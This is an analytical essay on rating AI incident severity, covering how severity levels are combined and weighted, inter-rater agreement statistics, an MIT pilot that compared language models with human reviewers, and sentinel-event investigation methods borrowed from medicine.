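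An incident's highest level also doesn't show how many columns reached it. Gomez and colleagues rated the sexual deepfakes that users made with Grok at level 3 in several columns and level 4 in none, although they judged the pattern as a whole to be worse than that. The same thing happened with psychological harm from chatbots. The scale has no rule for combining several 3s. Under DORA, a firm can reach the reporting threshold by crossing two lesser ones, and a database could use a similar rule, such as flagging any incident with level 3 in at least three columns. The number three would be arbitrary, and a single harm could trigger the flag if columns overlap, but readers would at least know the rule.

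### Why levels cannot be averaged

The labels 1 to 5 give only the order of severity, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose two companies have ten incidents each. All of company A's are level 2, while company B has eight at level 1 and two at level 3. To compare the companies' total severity, an analyst must first decide how much worse each level is than the one below.

| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | Company A | Company B | Worse record |
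|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (equal steps) | 20 | 14 | A |
| 1, 3, 10 (growing steps) | 30 | 28 | A |
| 1, 10, 100 (tenfold steps, as INES intends) | 100 | 208 | B |

The last two sets of weights are both defensible. Both reflect the common view that a substantial harm is many times worse than a negligible one, and specialists have chosen both. Yet they rank the companies in opposite orders. Every row of the table covers the same incidents, so the difference in ranking comes only from the weights.

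Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. If both companies have the same number of incidents, the analyst can count how many each has at level 2 or above, at level 3 or above, and so on. If one company has at least as many on every count, and more on at least one, it has the worse record under any weights that rise with severity. Here A has more incidents at level 2 or above (ten against two), but B has more at level 3 or above (two against none), so the analyst must make a judgement about weights to decide which record is worse.

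Publishing incident counts by severity level lets readers decide for themselves how much weight to give each level. An organisation that needs a single total can publish the weights it chose and show the total under several sets of weights. US transport officials similarly assign a dollar value to each level of the KABCO injury scale to compare the benefits of road improvements.

### Self-driving cars weighted by severity

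In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried severity weighting on 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AIID, dated between July 2014 and February 2025. They gave negligible incidents a weight of 1, minor ones 3, substantial ones 10 and severe ones 50, and added up the weights for each month. They describe the weights as inspired by KABCO.

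The unweighted monthly count of incidents was flat over the decade. The severity-weighted count rose slightly, with a p-value of 0.078, meaning that a trend at least that strong would appear about 8% of the time if severity were not changing. The researchers suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact, but the evidence is weak even if the weights are right.

The ratings are a larger problem. They come from a field in the tracker that estimates an incident's effect on national security. No incident was rated severe, and only three were rated substantial: a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian, the navigation app Waze's role in a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented what its driving software could do. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018 would both get the highest rating on KABCO, but neither is among the three,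 so each had a weight of 3 at most. The series therefore counts the allegations about Tesla's marketing as at least three times as severe as either death.

Abraham and colleagues note most of these limits and recommend that future incident reports use a tested scale such as KABCO. With the ratings they had, 72 of the 75 incidents were negligible or minor. The 39 minor incidents account for 117 of the series' 180 points, so the trend depends mainly on when a rater chose "minor" over "negligible".

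### Measuring concentration instead of severity

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses no weights. It adapts the Gini index, which economists use to measure how unequally people share income. The index is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has almost all of it. The paper replaces people with the five severity levels, and income with the number of incidents at each level.

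The researchers used a copy of the tracker's data from June 2026, which covers 1,498 incidents and ten types of harm. The tracker rates each type on three "pathways": direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model infers from the description. For each type, the researchers made a table with a row for each level and a column for each pathway. They then took every possible group of rows and calculated what share of each column's incidents the group contains. Five rows give 32 possible groups. Each group's three shares are plotted as one point, and the points outline a solid called a Lorenz zonoid, which is fatter when the rows are more unequal.

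One of their two main summary scores measures the average distance between pairs of rows:

R = (1 / 2dn²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² )

Here aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level i on pathway s, āₛ is the average of column s, n is the number of levels (5) and d is the number of pathways (3). The formula uses the number of incidents at each level but not which level is worse, so swapping the negligible and catastrophic rows would leave R the same. If every incident had the same level on all three pathways, R would be 0.462, whether that level was negligible or catastrophic.

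Environmental damage comes first in the resulting ranking, with a score of 0.461, because almost no incident damaged the environment. In an earlier version of the tracker, only one incident had a direct environmental rating above negligible, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page. Malicious content comes last because its incidents are spread more widely across the levels, including the higher ones.

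Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score does not by itself mean greater severity or more victims, but they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention when setting priorities. That suggestion seems wrong for this dataset, because it would direct attention to the types of harm that incidents hardly ever cause.

The same paper reports an older score, from *AI Harmonics* (2025), which does use the order of the levels. For direct harm, it ranks malicious content first and environmental damage last, almost the reverse of the zonoid ranking. Its designers wanted to avoid assuming any distance between levels, but the score is the area under a curve that plots evenly spaced ranks against the cumulative share of incidents. That area increases whenever the average rating does, so on these data the score ranks types of harm in the same order as assuming equal steps between levels.

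### Harms that fit badly

Psychological harm, like loss of dignity, has few outward signs, and the original ten columns had no obvious place for it. A rater who wanted to record a user's despair after months with a chatbot had to classify it as physical injury or toxic content.

The tracker added a column for psychological harm, which is better than forcing the harm into the wrong column and lets readers search for it directly. But the new column still needs levels that raters can apply. The CTCAE criteria for depression could be a model, because they describe what the person can no longer do. A low level could be distress that passes, a middle level could be missed work or a visit to a doctor, and a high level could be a hospital stay. For loss of liberty, the levels could be based on the number of days in custody.

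Adding a column can raise an incident's highest rating but never lower it, so the average severity may jump in the month of the change unless older incidents are rated again. The AI Incident Tracker (2025) reclassified its whole dataset when it replaced its 0–10 scale with a 1–5 scale that June. Columns can also overlap. A sexual deepfake of a child could count under child exploitation, psychological harm, toxic content, rights, and privacy, so adding up the columns would count it five times.

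No set of columns will cover every harm. The tracker rates single incidents, and its developers acknowledge that it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The expert survey also asked about harm to AI systems, which none of its ten columns covered. Participants had to adapt the human rights column, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the framing more than their view of the risk's importance.

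Gomez and colleagues propose adjusting severity for vulnerable people, since the same chatbot reply may do much more harm to a user with psychosis. This makes sense for rating potential severity, when nobody yet knows what the reply did. But if the rater has already graded the actual effect, raising the level for vulnerability would count it twice. For example, a week in hospital should get the same actual severity rating regardless of the user's vulnerability.

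### A record with separate fields

An editor can avoid most of these problems by recording the parts of severity separately and letting readers decide whether and how to combine them. The format below, an untested illustration, has one row for each type of harm in an incident.

- **Actual severity:** the worst harm that happened to any one person, as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. "Not reported" is a separate value. Each type of harm needs its own examples of mild, moderate and severe.
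- **Potential severity:** the worst harm to any one person if the thing that stopped or limited the harm had failed.
- **Number affected:** a range, split by level where the sources allow it.
- **Reversibility:** what someone could still undo, and what they could not.
- **Certainty:** how good the evidence for the other fields is. Whether the AI system caused the harm has its own labels.

| Incident and type of harm | Actual severity | Potential severity | Number affected | Reversibility | Certainty |
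|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe, psychological | Mild | Moderate, if the note had spread to other doctors | 1 | The clinic can correct the note, but not the distress | Low: one news story |
| AI scribe, physical | Not reported | Moderate, if a doctor had withheld a painkiller | 0 or 1 | Unknown | Low: one news story |
| Bear repellent at a warehouse, physical | At least moderate | Death | 54 treated, 24 of them in hospital | Unknown | Fairly high for the numbers, low for lasting effects |
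| Moltbook database, privacy | Mild | Severe, if criminals had used the tokens | About 35,000 email addresses | The company can replace tokens, but cannot recall copied addresses | High for the exposure, low for who else got in |

Reversibility should have its own field because two equally severe harms can differ greatly in how long they last. Gomez and colleagues assess it by asking in turn whether someone can contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore the technical state, and restore society to how it was. With the Grok deepfakes, the company could contain the source by switching off the feature, but nobody could delete every copy of the images.

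Separate fields also make corrections easier. If a reporter learned that a doctor had refused the patient a painkiller because of the scribe's false note, the editor would change the actual severity of the physical harm from "not reported" to "moderate", the number affected to 1, and the certainty to match the new evidence. The row for her distress would not change.

A reader who wants a single level can still calculate one. The higher of actual and potential severity approximates CSET's early scale, and actual severity and the number of people affected are enough to place most physical harm on the MIT scale. The separate ratings can't be recovered from a single level, because a rating such as "severe" in CSETv0 doesn't show whether the person survived.

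## Getting raters to agree on severity

Two editors can fill in the same record from the same article and still choose different severity levels. One may rate the bear repellent accident moderate because she assumes the workers recovered, while another may rate it severe because one worker was in critical condition. If editors often disagree like this, a rise in incidents rated severe could mean only that a stricter editor joined the team. The people who run a database therefore need to measure how closely its raters agree, especially if they use a language model to assign the ratings.

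### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of incidents that both raters gave the same level. In this invented example, two raters grade 20 incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Rater A | Rater B | Incidents | Weight of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 9/16 |

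The raters agree on 16 of the 20 incidents, or 80%, but they would have agreed on some by luck. Rater A gave level 1 to 13 incidents and rater B gave it to 9. If both had dealt out their levels at random, they would have agreed on level 1 in 13/20 × 9/20, or about 29%, of cases. Adding the matching figures for levels 2 and 3 brings chance agreement to 38.5%. Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) = 0.67

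Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Plain kappa treats a 1 against a 2 as seriously as a 1 against a 4. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa, dealt with this in a later paper (Cohen (1968), *Weighted kappa*) by giving each disagreement a weight. In the common quadratic version, the weight grows with the square of the distance between the levels:

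wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

κ(weighted) = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The two raters' levels are i and j, and k is the number of levels. The share of incidents with that pair of ratings is oᵢⱼ, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. On a five-level scale, ratings of 1 and 2 have a weight of 1/16, ratings of 1 and 4 have a weight of 9/16, and ratings of 1 and 5 have the maximum weight of 1. In the example, the weighted disagreement is (3 × 1/16 + 1 × 9/16) / 20 = 0.0375. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is 0.0875, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.0375/0.0875 = 0.57.

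One incident, which one rater scored 1 and the other scored 4, accounts for three-quarters of that disagreement. If rater B had given it a 2, exact agreement would still be 80% and plain kappa 0.67, but weighted kappa would rise to 0.82. With few incidents, one misread article can move the result from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the usual verbal scale.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Most AI incidents cause only one or two types of harm. A rater who grades a false entry by an AI scribe on ten types of harm will enter level 1, "negligible", for environmental damage, infrastructure and most of the rest. Suppose two raters each make the same 100 ratings of this kind. Both choose level 1 in 90 cases. In five cases only the first rater chooses level 2, and in another five only the second does. Exact agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

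The raters never agreed on which incident did any harm, so their 90% agreement shows mainly that most of the boxes were easy to fill in.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the dogs failed and the vets still agreed on 53, kappa rose to 0.77. A kappa from a sample of mostly harmless incidents is therefore not comparable with one from a sample of serious incidents.

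According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes noticeable once one category covers more than about 60% of cases, and the statistic AC1 is steadier. In the invented example with 90% agreement, AC1 would be about 0.9, which hides the raters' failure to agree on a single harm. It is better to publish agreement for each level alongside kappa. Kowalska and colleagues do this by doubling the number of cases that both raters put in a category and dividing by the total number of times the two raters used it. The vets' agreement was 94% for dogs that passed and 22% for dogs that failed.

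### The MIT pilot of June 2026

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested its AI Incident Tracker on ten incidents, at least one from each of its seven broad domains of risk. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately and followed the same instructions as the software. They could not use outside information. Afterwards they discussed their differences and agreed on a label for every rating.

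Eight language models then classified the same incidents: Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

| What they classified | Ratings | Models compared with the two reviewers, original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, five levels for each of ten types of harm | 100 | Several models matched or beat them |
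| Risk level under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable | 10 | Models did much worse |
| Cause, in three parts | 30 | Every model beat them |
| Domain of risk, one of 7 | 10 | Most models were about level |
| Subdomain of risk, one of 24 | 10 | The weaker models fell short by about one incident |

Before their discussion, the reviewers' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity, conventionally called "fair", and 0.56 for the EU risk level, called "moderate". Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded the reviewers' kappa for severity by the widest margins. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models had kappas below zero, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance.

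The researchers then had Opus 4.6 help clarify the EU instructions. It read the models' explanations, focusing on ratings that differed from the consensus, and proposed five clarifications. The researchers tested each one alone and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five classifications.

They also ran each model three times on each incident to see how often it repeated its own answer. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five classifications, and Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, averaging 69%. Because Haiku 4.5's answers varied this much, its place among the three strongest models on severity may be partly luck.

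### What the pilot supports

The hundred severity ratings come from only ten incidents. A reviewer who misunderstands one article may get several of its ten ratings wrong, so the ratings are not independent. Kowalska and colleagues warn of the same problem in animal research, where counting both eyes of one animal as separate cases makes a result look more precise than it is. If ratings of the same incident had a correlation of 0.3, a standard approximation suggests the hundred would hold about as much information as 27 independent ratings. The human figure of 0.31 and the gaps between models are therefore rough estimates.

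The comparison also favours the models because the researchers compared each model with the consensus but the two humans with each other. If two reviewers agree on 60 of 100 ratings and each wins half of the other 40 in discussion, each matches the consensus 80 times. A model that matches it 70 times would beat the "human baseline" of 60 but do worse than either human.

Mengesha and colleagues used a fairer comparison when they tested whether a model could match incidents to their search questions. They treated the model as one more rater and calculated kappa for every pair of raters. On injuries from self-driving vehicles, kappa averaged 0.69 between the model and a human and 0.56 between two humans. On chatbots and self-harm, the averages were 0.81 and 0.68. They call this a sanity check, given that they had three or four human raters per topic and ran one model once. Despite its higher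 overall averages, the model agreed less with humans than they did with each other on whether the right kind of harm had occurred in the vehicle cases, with average kappas of 0.51 and 0.80.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a formal test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test leaves out one human at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining humans about as well as that person did. It requires the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It needs at least three human ratings per item, and about 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% with the best instructions for each model. The MIT pilot had too few raters and incidents for this test.

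Another weakness is that the revised instructions were tested on the incidents that inspired them. Opus 4.6 suggested changes based on where models had departed from the consensus on ten incidents, and the researchers tested those changes on the same ten. Some of the improvement may not carry over to new incidents. This objection applies mainly to the EU risk level, because the models' severity scores came from the original instructions. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has the same weakness with a larger sample. Its researchers refined their instructions and reapplied them to the same 100 incidents, and kappa reached 0.97.

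Agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. If a journalist never asked about injuries, two experts and a model might all wrongly rate physical harm as "negligible". The pilot measured only agreement, so its conclusion that models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" goes further than its data.

MIT summarizes this result for the tracker's users by telling them that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Users who don't know that the experts' agreement on severity was 0.31 will probably find this more reassuring than they should.

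Low agreement on severity is common in medicine too. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 Korean nurses to grade nine hospital scenarios on a seven-step scale of harm. The scenarios were based on cases that a nurses' association had published. Kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 in two earlier studies that used a similar scale. These kappas are not quadratically weighted, so they can be compared only loosely with 0.31.

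### Earlier spot checks

Mylius informally checked an earlier version of the tracker in 2025. He estimated that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. Larger gaps also occurred, some because the source reports were thin or contradictory. Disagreement was more common for types of harm defined in words than for those defined by numerical thresholds.

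An error rate of 20% is compatible with a kappa of 0.31. If most incidents are rated negligible, a tool's ratings can match a human's most of the time and still differ on many of the incidents that did harm. The spot checks also used the tracker's old 0–10 scale, where a gap of one or two levels is smaller than on the current scale.

### How language models use a scale

Models may make systematic errors that an overall agreement score hides. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models grade 597 clock drawings from a common dementia test on a scale of 0 to 5. The best model, GPT-5, came within one level of the human score 92% of the time, about as often as specialised image software. But all the models underused the ends of the scale, often scoring a 0 as a 1 and a 5 as a 4. Showing GPT-5 thirty graded drawings, five for each level, did not eliminate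 this tendency.

Rating news reports is a different task, so the tracker's models may not behave this way. If they do, they will rate some severe incidents, the ones readers most want to find, as merely substantial. These errors would barely lower quadratic weighted kappa, because an error of one level on a five-level scale has a weight of only 1/16.

The presentation of a scale also affects ratings. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models' scores depend on the range of numbers they can choose from. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, identify biases from the order in which the instructions list the levels and from the labels for each score. Reversing the list of levels, without changing any definition, could therefore shift the ratings of a whole database.

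### Why the type of harm is easier to choose

Raters usually agree more about what kind of harm occurred than about how severe it was. Allmendinger and colleagues had the model Claude Opus 5.5 label their incidents, and a human coder labelled 100 of them. Kappa across all the labels was 0.92. On risk type (which of 24 kinds of harm an incident involved), Opus 5.5 and a smaller model from the same company scored between 0.88 and 0.90.

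A few words in an article are often enough to identify an incident's type. A scam with a cloned voice is fraud whether the victim lost $50 or $5 million, but raters can't grade its severity without knowing the amount. Severity levels also divide a continuum, so many cases fall close to a boundary.

The instructions also helped. Coders settle close calls by answering a fixed series of questions, starting with whether a person deliberately used AI to do harm. They must support every label with an exact quotation, and a label is void if its quotation is not in the source. If no quotation supports any label, the coder enters "unknown".

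Part of the gap between 0.9 for type and 0.31 for severity comes from how the statistic corrects for chance agreement. Chance agreement is more likely on severity, where ratings cluster at "negligible", than on type, where incidents are spread over many categories. Two models from one company may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Raters don't always find it easier to agree on type than on severity. In *Getting the whole story*, which compares patients' complaints with hospital staff's reports, two coders had a weighted kappa of 0.63 on the level of harm but an AC1 of only 0.55 on the category of problem. Four reviewers in *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* reached moderate agreement on severity but only fair agreement across 18 categories of error. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, one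 reviewer classified 1,200 AI incidents by type of security risk without seeing the models' answers, and disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time. The analysis attributes this to ambiguous categories. Type is easier to agree on only when the categories are defined so that they seldom overlap.

### A rating procedure

Editors should start with example cases for each level, chosen separately for each type of harm. Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, tested a similar approach in four intensive care units for newborns. Pairs of staff first graded medical problems with a general scale, then took a short training course and switched to a scale with specific criteria for 35 common conditions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is interpreted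 much like weighted kappa. Agreement rose from 0.65 to 0.80 for conditions with their own criteria, but fell from 0.70 to 0.32 for the others, which staff graded with the new scale's general wording. The fall is based on only about 35 cases in each phase, but it suggests that better general definitions can't replace criteria specific to each harm.

Raters also need an "insufficient information" option, because otherwise they will record missing evidence as "negligible". This answer has no place on an ordered scale, so the analyst has to leave it out of weighted kappa. The analyst also has to publish how often each rater used it, because otherwise raters could raise their kappa by using it for every hard case.

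Next, two people should rate a trial batch without seeing each other's answers or a model's. They then discuss their differences and rewrite the instructions wherever the wording caused them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes this process for 156 technical failures. Two raters labelled about a fifth of them, reconciled their answers and refined the rules. A later check on 31 failures found near-perfect agreement on the type of cause (kappa 0.89), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.00.

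Once the instructions are stable, two people rate each incident blind, and a third settles any disagreement after reading the sources. A small database can do this for every entry. A large one may have to let a model rate most entries and send people a random sample, along with every incident that the model rates severe or cannot rate. The random sample is the only way to find severe incidents that the model rated too low.

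Before relying on a model, the editors should set aside about 100 incidents that three people have rated, and never use them to write or improve the model's instructions. The MIT researchers plan to keep such a held-out set. It should contain more severe incidents than a random draw would, so that there are enough to test the model at the top levels. The editors can then run the model several times and compare its ratings with each person's at each severity level. If they change the instructions in response to the results, they need new incidents for the next test.

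When the editors adopt a new model or a new scale, they need to rate the held-out incidents again and then the whole database. They should keep the old ratings so that others can see how much of a trend came from the change.

The last step is to publish the individual ratings with the final one. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 110 nurses rated a mislabelled specimen as moderate harm, 66 as severe, and 103 as the highest level, which covers errors that may have led to a death. A single label would not show that disagreement. If a man spent a month in jail after a false face match, the entry might read "severe (raters: moderate, severe; third rater: severe; model: moderate in two of three runs)". An analyst could then check whether an apparent rise in severe incidents remains when the lowest rating is used for every disputed case.

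## Investigating a single serious event

A sentinel event is a single event serious enough, or preventable enough, to deserve its own investigation. Most methods for learning from incidents need many cases. Raters may agree that someone should find out how a false arrest happened, even if they cannot agree whether to rate it moderate or severe.

### Events that should not happen

The idea began as a way to measure the quality of medical care. *Measuring the quality of medical care* (Rutstein, Berenberg and colleagues, 1976) sorted illnesses into three groups. In the first group, a single case of disease, disability or untimely death justified asking "Why did it happen?" In the second, only a critical rise in the rate counted as a sign of poor care. The third held broad categories of illness that needed more study.

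Polio belongs in the first group. A vaccine prevents it, so one case points to a breakdown in vaccination. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984), a later paper on diseases caused by work, gives the tests for putting a condition on the original list: an ordinary doctor can recognise it fairly easily, good care could have prevented or managed it, and one case justifies a careful search for fixable causes.

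A group of obstetricians in New York had worked this way in the 1930s, reviewing every maternal death in the city. Rutstein and colleagues write that maternal deaths fell rapidly afterward. Mullan and Murthy (1991), in *Occupational Sentinel Health Events*, credit the reviews with the drop. The first claim is safer, because the first effective drugs against infection after childbirth also arrived in the 1930s.

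Research on occupational disease distinguishes illnesses that are almost always caused by work from those that only sometimes are. Coal miners' lung disease hardly ever occurs without exposure to coal dust, so a single case strongly suggests that the patient worked in a mine. Asbestos can cause lung cancer, but smoking causes most cases, so a doctor has to ask about both. AI incidents divide in a similar way. A voice-cloning scam requires an AI system, but a lawyer can produce a false citation without one.

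The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and other health care organisations, made the idea a formal policy in 1996. Its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines a sentinel event mainly by its outcome: death, permanent harm or severe harm not caused mainly by the patient's illness. But its list of examples includes some events that count even if the patient is unhurt, such as surgery on the wrong patient, a transfusion of incompatible blood, or a fire during treatment. The list therefore covers two reasons to investigate: the harm was grave, or the event should have been impossible.

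After a sentinel event, the organisation has 45 business days to analyse the causes and write a plan to correct them. If it is unsure whether an event qualifies, it must analyse the event anyway. It does not have to report the event to the Joint Commission, and having had one does not affect its accreditation, although ignoring one can. These terms give organisations less reason to hide events. Because reporting is voluntary, the Joint Commission's figures depend on which organisations choose to report.

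According to NAHQ's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting*, the Joint Commission will replace its list from January 2027 with one from NQF, another American health care quality body. NQF (2026) describes the events on its list as serious and largely preventable, and says only that they "may be indicative" of a problem in the underlying safety systems.

### What one event can prove

The reasoning behind a sentinel event has two premises and a conclusion.

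1. If the safeguards work, an event of this kind does not happen, or happens extremely rarely.
2. It happened.
3. So a safeguard probably failed, or nobody had put one in place.

This argument is attractive for AI because it needs neither a count of other incidents nor a figure for exposure, but it depends heavily on the first premise. *Sentinel Amenable Mortality*, a study of avoidable deaths, restates that premise for medicine, saying that the conditions on Rutstein's list "should not occur in an adequately functioning healthcare system". The premise nearly holds for polio in a vaccinated population, but it is false for a fatal crash in a large robotaxi fleet, because even a very safe fleet will have one if it drives far enough. A chatbot's wrong answer is even weaker evidence of a faulty system. Robotaxi crashes and chatbot errors both belong in Rutstein's second group, where investigators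 watch the rate.

A single event can show that a safeguard failed once, but not how often it fails or whether a competitor's is better. One event is also usually not enough to establish a new kind of hazard. When Mullan and Murthy updated the list of occupational diseases, they accepted case reports only if more than one described a similar industry and occupation. They put 85 of the 314 articles they reviewed on hold until someone confirmed the findings, and many of those 85 were case reports. A doctor who saw the first case of an unknown lung disease in a factory worker would be right to investigate, but would need more cases before blaming the factory.

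Organisations outside medicine have the same difficulty. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to learn from rare events. An organisation can experience the event more richly, for example by collecting accounts from everyone involved. It can also simulate experience it never had by working out what nearly happened. The researchers caution that neither method is guaranteed to produce valid knowledge. People in an organisation need to agree on what an event meant, but an account they all accept can still be wrong.

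### Choosing which events to investigate

Hospitals usually investigate a sentinel event through root cause analysis. A team reconstructs what happened and keeps asking why until it reaches causes the hospital can change. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) found that hospitals did this inconsistently, and that the same or similar events recurred in hospitals that had already analysed them. The foundation's expert panel proposed a revised method, RCA2 ("RCA squared"), in which the second A stands for action.

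RCA2 changes which events get a full review. Many hospitals had investigated only when a patient was harmed. Under RCA2, one trained person gives each event two severity grades, one for what happened and one for a reasonable worst case, and uses the higher. The same person estimates how often such an event is likely to happen at that hospital. A table then combines severity and frequency into a score from 1 to 3, and a score of 3 requires a full review.

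| Event | Actual severity | Plausible worst case | Frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, but has no fracture | Minor | Catastrophic | Several times in one to two years | 3 |
| A heart monitor's alarm fails, and the patient, who had an order not to resuscitate, dies | Not applicable | Catastrophic | Once in two to five years | 3 |
| An MRI magnet pulls in an oxygen cylinder; nobody is hurt, but the scanner is out of use for five days | Moderate | Catastrophic | Once in two to five years | 3 |

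A hospital that looked only at harm to patients would have skipped all three. The alarm did not cause the patient's death, since nurses saw the abnormal heart rhythm and correctly followed the order. The same fault could have killed someone if a different patient had been in the bed or no nurse had been in the room.

Any event with a catastrophic worst case scores 3, even if it is likely to happen only once in thirty years. This makes the score less sensitive to a bad guess about frequency, but more dependent on the guess about the worst case. The rule could also create too much work, because near misses are 10 to 300 times as common as the harm they could lead to. To address this, the panel recommends reviewing similar near misses together every three or six months and looking for common causes.

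### From a timeline to a remedy

A full review should begin within 72 hours and finish within 30 to 45 days. The panel recommends a team of four to six people, none of whom took part in the event. People who did may feel guilty and demand excessive remedies, or steer the discussion away from their own role, so the team interviews them instead. At least one team member should be unfamiliar with the procedure under review.

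The team draws a timeline and marks what it does not know. It visits the site, examines the equipment, and compares what happened with what should have happened. Then it looks for the reason behind each difference and lists the contributing factors, with evidence for each. "Human error" does not count as an explanation, because if one well-trained person made a mistake in ordinary working conditions, another could make the same mistake.

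RCA2 ranks remedies by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The last column of this table adds invented examples for an AI scribe like the one in incident 1695.

| Strength | Hospital example | AI scribe example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that physically cannot connect to the wrong device | Software that cannot enter drug use without a matching passage in the recording |
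| Intermediate | A checklist before surgery | A short list of sensitive entries that the doctor must confirm one at a time |
| Weaker | Training, warning labels, a new policy | A notice that the notes may contain errors |

Every review should produce at least one remedy from the first two rows. One named person, rather than a committee, is responsible for carrying it out by a set date, and someone must measure whether it worked. For example, a hospital trying a new way of getting staff to clean their hands could watch 100 encounters with patients to see whether staff adopted it, and expect them to comply in 95. To see whether it helped patients, the hospital could also set a target of 20% fewer infections passed on by staff.

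### Whether investigations prevent the next event

In medicine, many studies have found that the recommendations that follow sentinel events have only a limited effect on safety, and the same events keep occurring, according to *Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis* (2025). England's National Health Service has collected more than four million incident reports since 2003, yet *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* finds a lack of evidence that care has become safer. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* describes falls, medication errors and surgical complications recurring year after year in many countries.

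Investigation may still be useful despite this evidence, because nobody knows how often the events would have recurred without it. A hospital that operates on the wrong patient once in ten years would need decades to demonstrate an improvement. If reviews end in a training course or a memo, the fault may also lie with those remedies rather than with the investigation. The 2025 study tested a short course in writing recommendations, given at a patient safety conference, and found that the recommendations improved. Better recommendations might reduce injuries, but the study did not measure injuries.

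Critics also object to the phrase "root cause", and RCA2 agrees, because it implies that an event has one cause when most have several. A team looking for a single cause may also stop at the first one it finds. After an AI scribe makes a false entry, one investigator could stop at a misheard word, another at the doctor who signed the note, and a third at the clinic that gave her six minutes per patient. All three could be right, but each would propose a different remedy.

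Hindsight, which makes near misses before an accident look like warnings that someone ignored, is harder to correct. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* describes a tank that explodes after several near misses. Before blaming the people who ignored them, an investigator should ask whether tanks had more near misses than the rest of the plant. If they did not, nobody had a reason to single out the tanks. The investigator therefore has to look for the same warning sign where nothing went wrong, which most accident reports never do.

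A NASA safety committee quoted by the RCA2 panel warned that people who fear blame give filtered accounts, and that disciplining someone can leave the real cause in place. Hospitals that follow RCA2 therefore send crimes and deliberately unsafe acts to a separate process and do not use safety reviews to punish staff.

### Ten AI incidents under one set of rules

Legislators and regulators have to decide in advance which single AI incidents deserve a response. Gomez and colleagues built a framework in which an assessor works through eight criteria to decide whether an incident needs international coordination. They then tested it on ten real incidents.

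1. **Causation:** was AI a causal factor?
2. **Scope:** does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model itself?
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
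5. **Harm:** what type of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility:** does permanent damage in one country affect others?
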